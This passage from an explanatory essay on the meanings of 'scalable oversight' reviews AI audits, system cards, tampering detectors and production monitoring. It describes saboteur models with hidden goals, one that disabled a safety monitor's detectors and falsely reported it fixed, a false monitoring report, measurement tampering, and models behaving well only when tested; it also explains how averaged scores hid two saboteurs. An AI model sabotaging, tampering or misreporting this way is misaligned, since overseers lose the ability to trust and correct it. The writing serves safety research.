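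All 56 models have a planted fault, so the benchmark measures how well an agent can identify the fault in a model known to have one. A company deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how often the agent would report a fault in a model that has none. That rate is harder to estimate because Sheshadri and colleagues didn't remove the original model's existing quirks, so some apparently wrong guesses may be real faults that nobody planted.

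### Telling saboteurs from sound models

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) also included good models. They trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic and added two benign versions. They ran Petri on all five, producing about 2,100 transcripts. Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

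He classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. Tossing a coin for each model would have a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right, so this is decent evidence that he could tell saboteurs from benign models. It shows more than pairwise discrimination would, because he judged each model separately.

The automatic summaries and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. Petri had found clear examples of sabotage by the other two, and almost always flagged them correctly in the individual transcripts. But those two models' average scores were no worse than those of the benign models, which also misbehaved in erratic ways. If 20 out of 2,100 transcripts contain blatant sabotage, and each scores 8 points worse than it otherwise would, the average changes by less than 0.08. Bowman found the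 sabotage by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for worrying behaviour.

This shows in practice how average quality differs from the worst case. The same grades could identify all three saboteurs, but averaging them hid two. A fixed pass mark wouldn't have helped either. Even the benign models scored significantly worse than Anthropic's released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a company that required a score that good would have rejected all five.

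One transcript resembles the case of a model that submits a clean fix while planning a back door in its reasoning. An employee pressed a saboteur model to release another AI model without permission. In its reasoning, the saboteur referred to its hidden goal of harming Anthropic and raised the possibility that the request was a test. It then checked the company's rules and correctly refused. A reviewer who graded only the action would have approved it, but the reasoning was strong evidence against the model.

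A bad run doesn't prove that a model is a saboteur. One of the benign models gave a clearly false report when it was supposed to be monitoring another system. None of the five met the strict definition of a good model.

The saboteurs were also easier to catch than careful ones would be, because Treutlein and colleagues hadn't trained them to hide what they were doing and the sabotage was often crude. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one made the monitor's detection functions return nothing and reported that the problem was fixed. An audit that catches this might still miss a model that behaves well whenever it suspects it is being tested.

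### The verdict in a system card

Anthropic uses similar methods on models it plans to release. It used auditing agents for the system cards of Claude 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A system card is a long report on capabilities and safety that is published with a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low".

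This rating is a verdict on more than the model. It relies on Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which divides the argument into separate claims. Some are about the models, such as that they are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, or to have severe misalignment that nobody has noticed. The alignment assessment is part of the evidence for the claim about misalignment. Another claim is that the company's monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. Better monitoring could therefore lower the risk even if the model stayed the same.

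The risk a model poses can even rise as its quality improves. *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, quotes Anthropic as calling the model its best-aligned so far by a significant margin and also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. A more capable model can do more harm on the rare occasions when it misbehaves.

Single runs can change the rating too. Three weeks before the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the risk rating from "very low" to "low". Anthropic said it had become less certain after incidents in which its models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi tentatively agreed that the risk was still low for the next version, but thought Anthropic's marginal judgements came down to "vibes".

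The cards also compare models, one test at a time. In long conversations, Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations. Which is better overall depends on how much each kind of harm matters. According to Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic says "safer than its predecessor" means only that a model scored better on a set of tests someone built.

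Critics have questioned how much such assessments can show. Redwood Research objected that the auditing games cited in the risk report for Mythos Preview weren't clearly representative. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises the concern that the AI evaluators mostly belong to the same family as the model they evaluate, so they may share its assumptions. These objections are reasons to be less confident in the verdict, but they aren't evidence that the models are unsafe.

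### Measurement tampering

Redwood Research's benchmark on measurement tampering combines the two kinds of work, because its detectors look inside a model but judge one output at a time. Measurement tampering is when an AI interferes with several measurements so that it appears to have succeeded. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets for testing ways to catch it.

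Each example has a text, several yes-or-no measurements, and a correct label for whether the desired outcome happened. In the trusted part of the data, the measurements are always right. In the untrusted part, some examples have all positive measurements even though the outcome didn't happen. Roger and colleagues call these *fake positives*. The detector has to distinguish them from real positives without access to the correct labels for the untrusted part.

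One dataset is a version of the diamond in the vault, written as short computer programs. The measurements check the shine, the hardness and the printed description of what is in the vault. In one fake positive, the diamond has been replaced by an equally hard rock, and the program has altered the other two checks so that they always pass. Another dataset is closer to the work of the bug-fixing AI. A function that is supposed to add two numbers doubles the first one instead, and it passes because the only tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

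The score is the probability that the detector ranks a random real positive above a random fake one, so guessing gives 50%. The score compares two outputs, not two models.

One of the better methods relies on failed tampering. When some measurements are positive and others negative, someone has probably tampered with some and missed the rest. The researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to recognise these cases. They then use it to look for the same signs of tampering in cases where all the measurements are positive.

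This method did best on a dataset of stories in which an AI with a profit target may forge a bank's website to fool an auditor. It also beat the simple baselines on a dataset about properties of texts. On both, it fell well short of a classifier trained on the correct labels. On the diamond dataset, four methods beat the baselines, but Roger and colleagues describe the gap between these methods and that classifier as large in their main text and small in their summary table.

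None of the methods helped much with the faulty functions. This is discouraging because Roger and colleagues considered that dataset the closest to a problem developers would soon face. The models they used could barely predict whether a function would pass its tests, so those models may have had little knowledge for a probe to find.

A good tampering detector counts as progress on scalable oversight by the commenter's definition, because it would help a reviewer decide whether a particular diamond is safe or a particular function works. It wouldn't show whether the model will tamper with something else later.

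### The experiments under each meaning

The table shows which work counts as progress under each meaning. "Partly" means the work solves part of the problem or an easier version of it.

| Work | Pairwise discrimination | Model-quality metric | Trajectory-level oversight | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHIFT on biographies | Partly | No | No | Readers recognised a bad classifier from its features, but had no good one for comparison |
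| Chatbot Arena votes | No | Partly | No | They rank models by popularity without showing whether any is good |
| Sandwiching (2022) | No | No | Yes | People gave better answers to set questions with a model's help |
| Debate, scored by accuracy | No | No | Yes | The judge decides which answer is right |
| Agent score difference | No | No | Yes | It measures how well a way of judging rewards honesty |
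| Debate during training | No | No | Yes | The judge's verdicts on solutions stayed reliable for longer |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | No | No | Partly | It improves oversight only if the strong model becomes a judge |
| Hidden-objective game | No | Partly | No | Auditors look for the fault in one model but don't score it |
| Anthropic's evaluation agent | Yes | Partly | No | Its tests separate models with a known kind of fault from models without it |
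| AuditBench | No | Partly | No | Agents name faults, but every model has one |
| Audit of five Claude models | Yes | Partly | No | The auditor told good models from bad by finding revealing runs |
| Opus 5.5 system card | No | Partly | No | The overall rating covers safeguards as well as the model |
| Measurement tampering | No | No | Yes | The detector judges one example at a time |

The audits get a "no" in the last column because they didn't make anyone better at judging a run. They did use judgements of runs, and the audit of five Claude models depended on them completely. If the sabotage had been as hard to recognise as a flaw in cryptographic code, Bowman could have read every transcript and still missed it. Better trajectory-level oversight would therefore improve audits too, whether or not auditing needs a separate name.

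### Do companies already use scalable oversight?

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* claims that there is no documented case of a leading lab using scalable oversight protocols in production. What this claim covers depends on the meaning of "scalable oversight". It comes straight after a mention of debate experiments. If it refers to debate and similar protocols, nothing Anthropic has published about its monitoring or audits contradicts it. A company might still use such a protocol privately.

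If scalable oversight means judging what a model did in a given run, the claim looks false, at least for Anthropic. Treutlein and colleagues write that Claude models monitor the actions of AI agents on the company's infrastructure. The *Risk Report* also covers automated monitoring of models during internal use, training and evaluation. The evidence for OpenAI is more anecdotal. The paper on comprehension audits quotes a pseudonymous researcher there who says people now have to ask another copy of GPT-6 Astra to read what the first one wrote.

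Anthropic has also had Claude check its own conversations since June 2026. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, Claude follows its reply with a short safety assessment that the user doesn't see. On Claude Fable 5, these assessments catch 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

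Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, the expensive classifier is always right, and the 1% is the share of harmless conversations that Claude flags. In a million conversations, Claude would flag 780 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about 7% of its flags would be correct. The flags are still useful if something more accurate then checks them. But the system mainly looks for harmful activity in a conversation, so it is a weaker example of overseeing a model than monitoring agents is.

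The claim also fails if scalable oversight means using AI to help score whole models, because auditing agents already contribute to system cards. It could hold if the term requires a metric that can reliably score any model, since nobody has one. If the term means discriminating between pairs of models, the claim is almost trivially true, but companies rarely face that problem.

The claim is hardest to defend under the 2016 definition, which the paper on comprehension audits also cites. The reward models that leading developers use in RLHF fit that definition well, because they learn from a limited number of human ratings and then grade many more answers than people could.

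The paper's own proposal is a comprehension audit, in which an independent auditor picks a piece of AI research and the people responsible have to explain it without help from an AI. If they can't, work on it stops until they can. The audit fits none of the three meanings because it judges the overseers, not the models. It might catch the reviewer who gave the cryptographic change an 8 because it looked professional, even if the change was safe.

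If a government required AI companies to use scalable oversight before releasing a model, a company with an AI monitor could claim to comply, and so could one that had only run an audit. A critic who took the term to mean debate could say that neither did. The government would have to specify whether companies must check individual actions, investigate the model or do both, and how accurate the checks must be.

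The same ambiguity could affect research funding, though funding calls that sort projects by any of these meanings are hard to find. A funder who adopted the commenter's definition would support a better tampering detector and turn down AuditBench, while one who wanted a metric for whole models would do the reverse. Research groups divide the work differently. Google DeepMind lists methods for strengthening overseers separately from evaluations of whole models, while Anthropic's *Alignment* page puts both model testing and the safety structures around models under one heading, "Evaluation and oversight".
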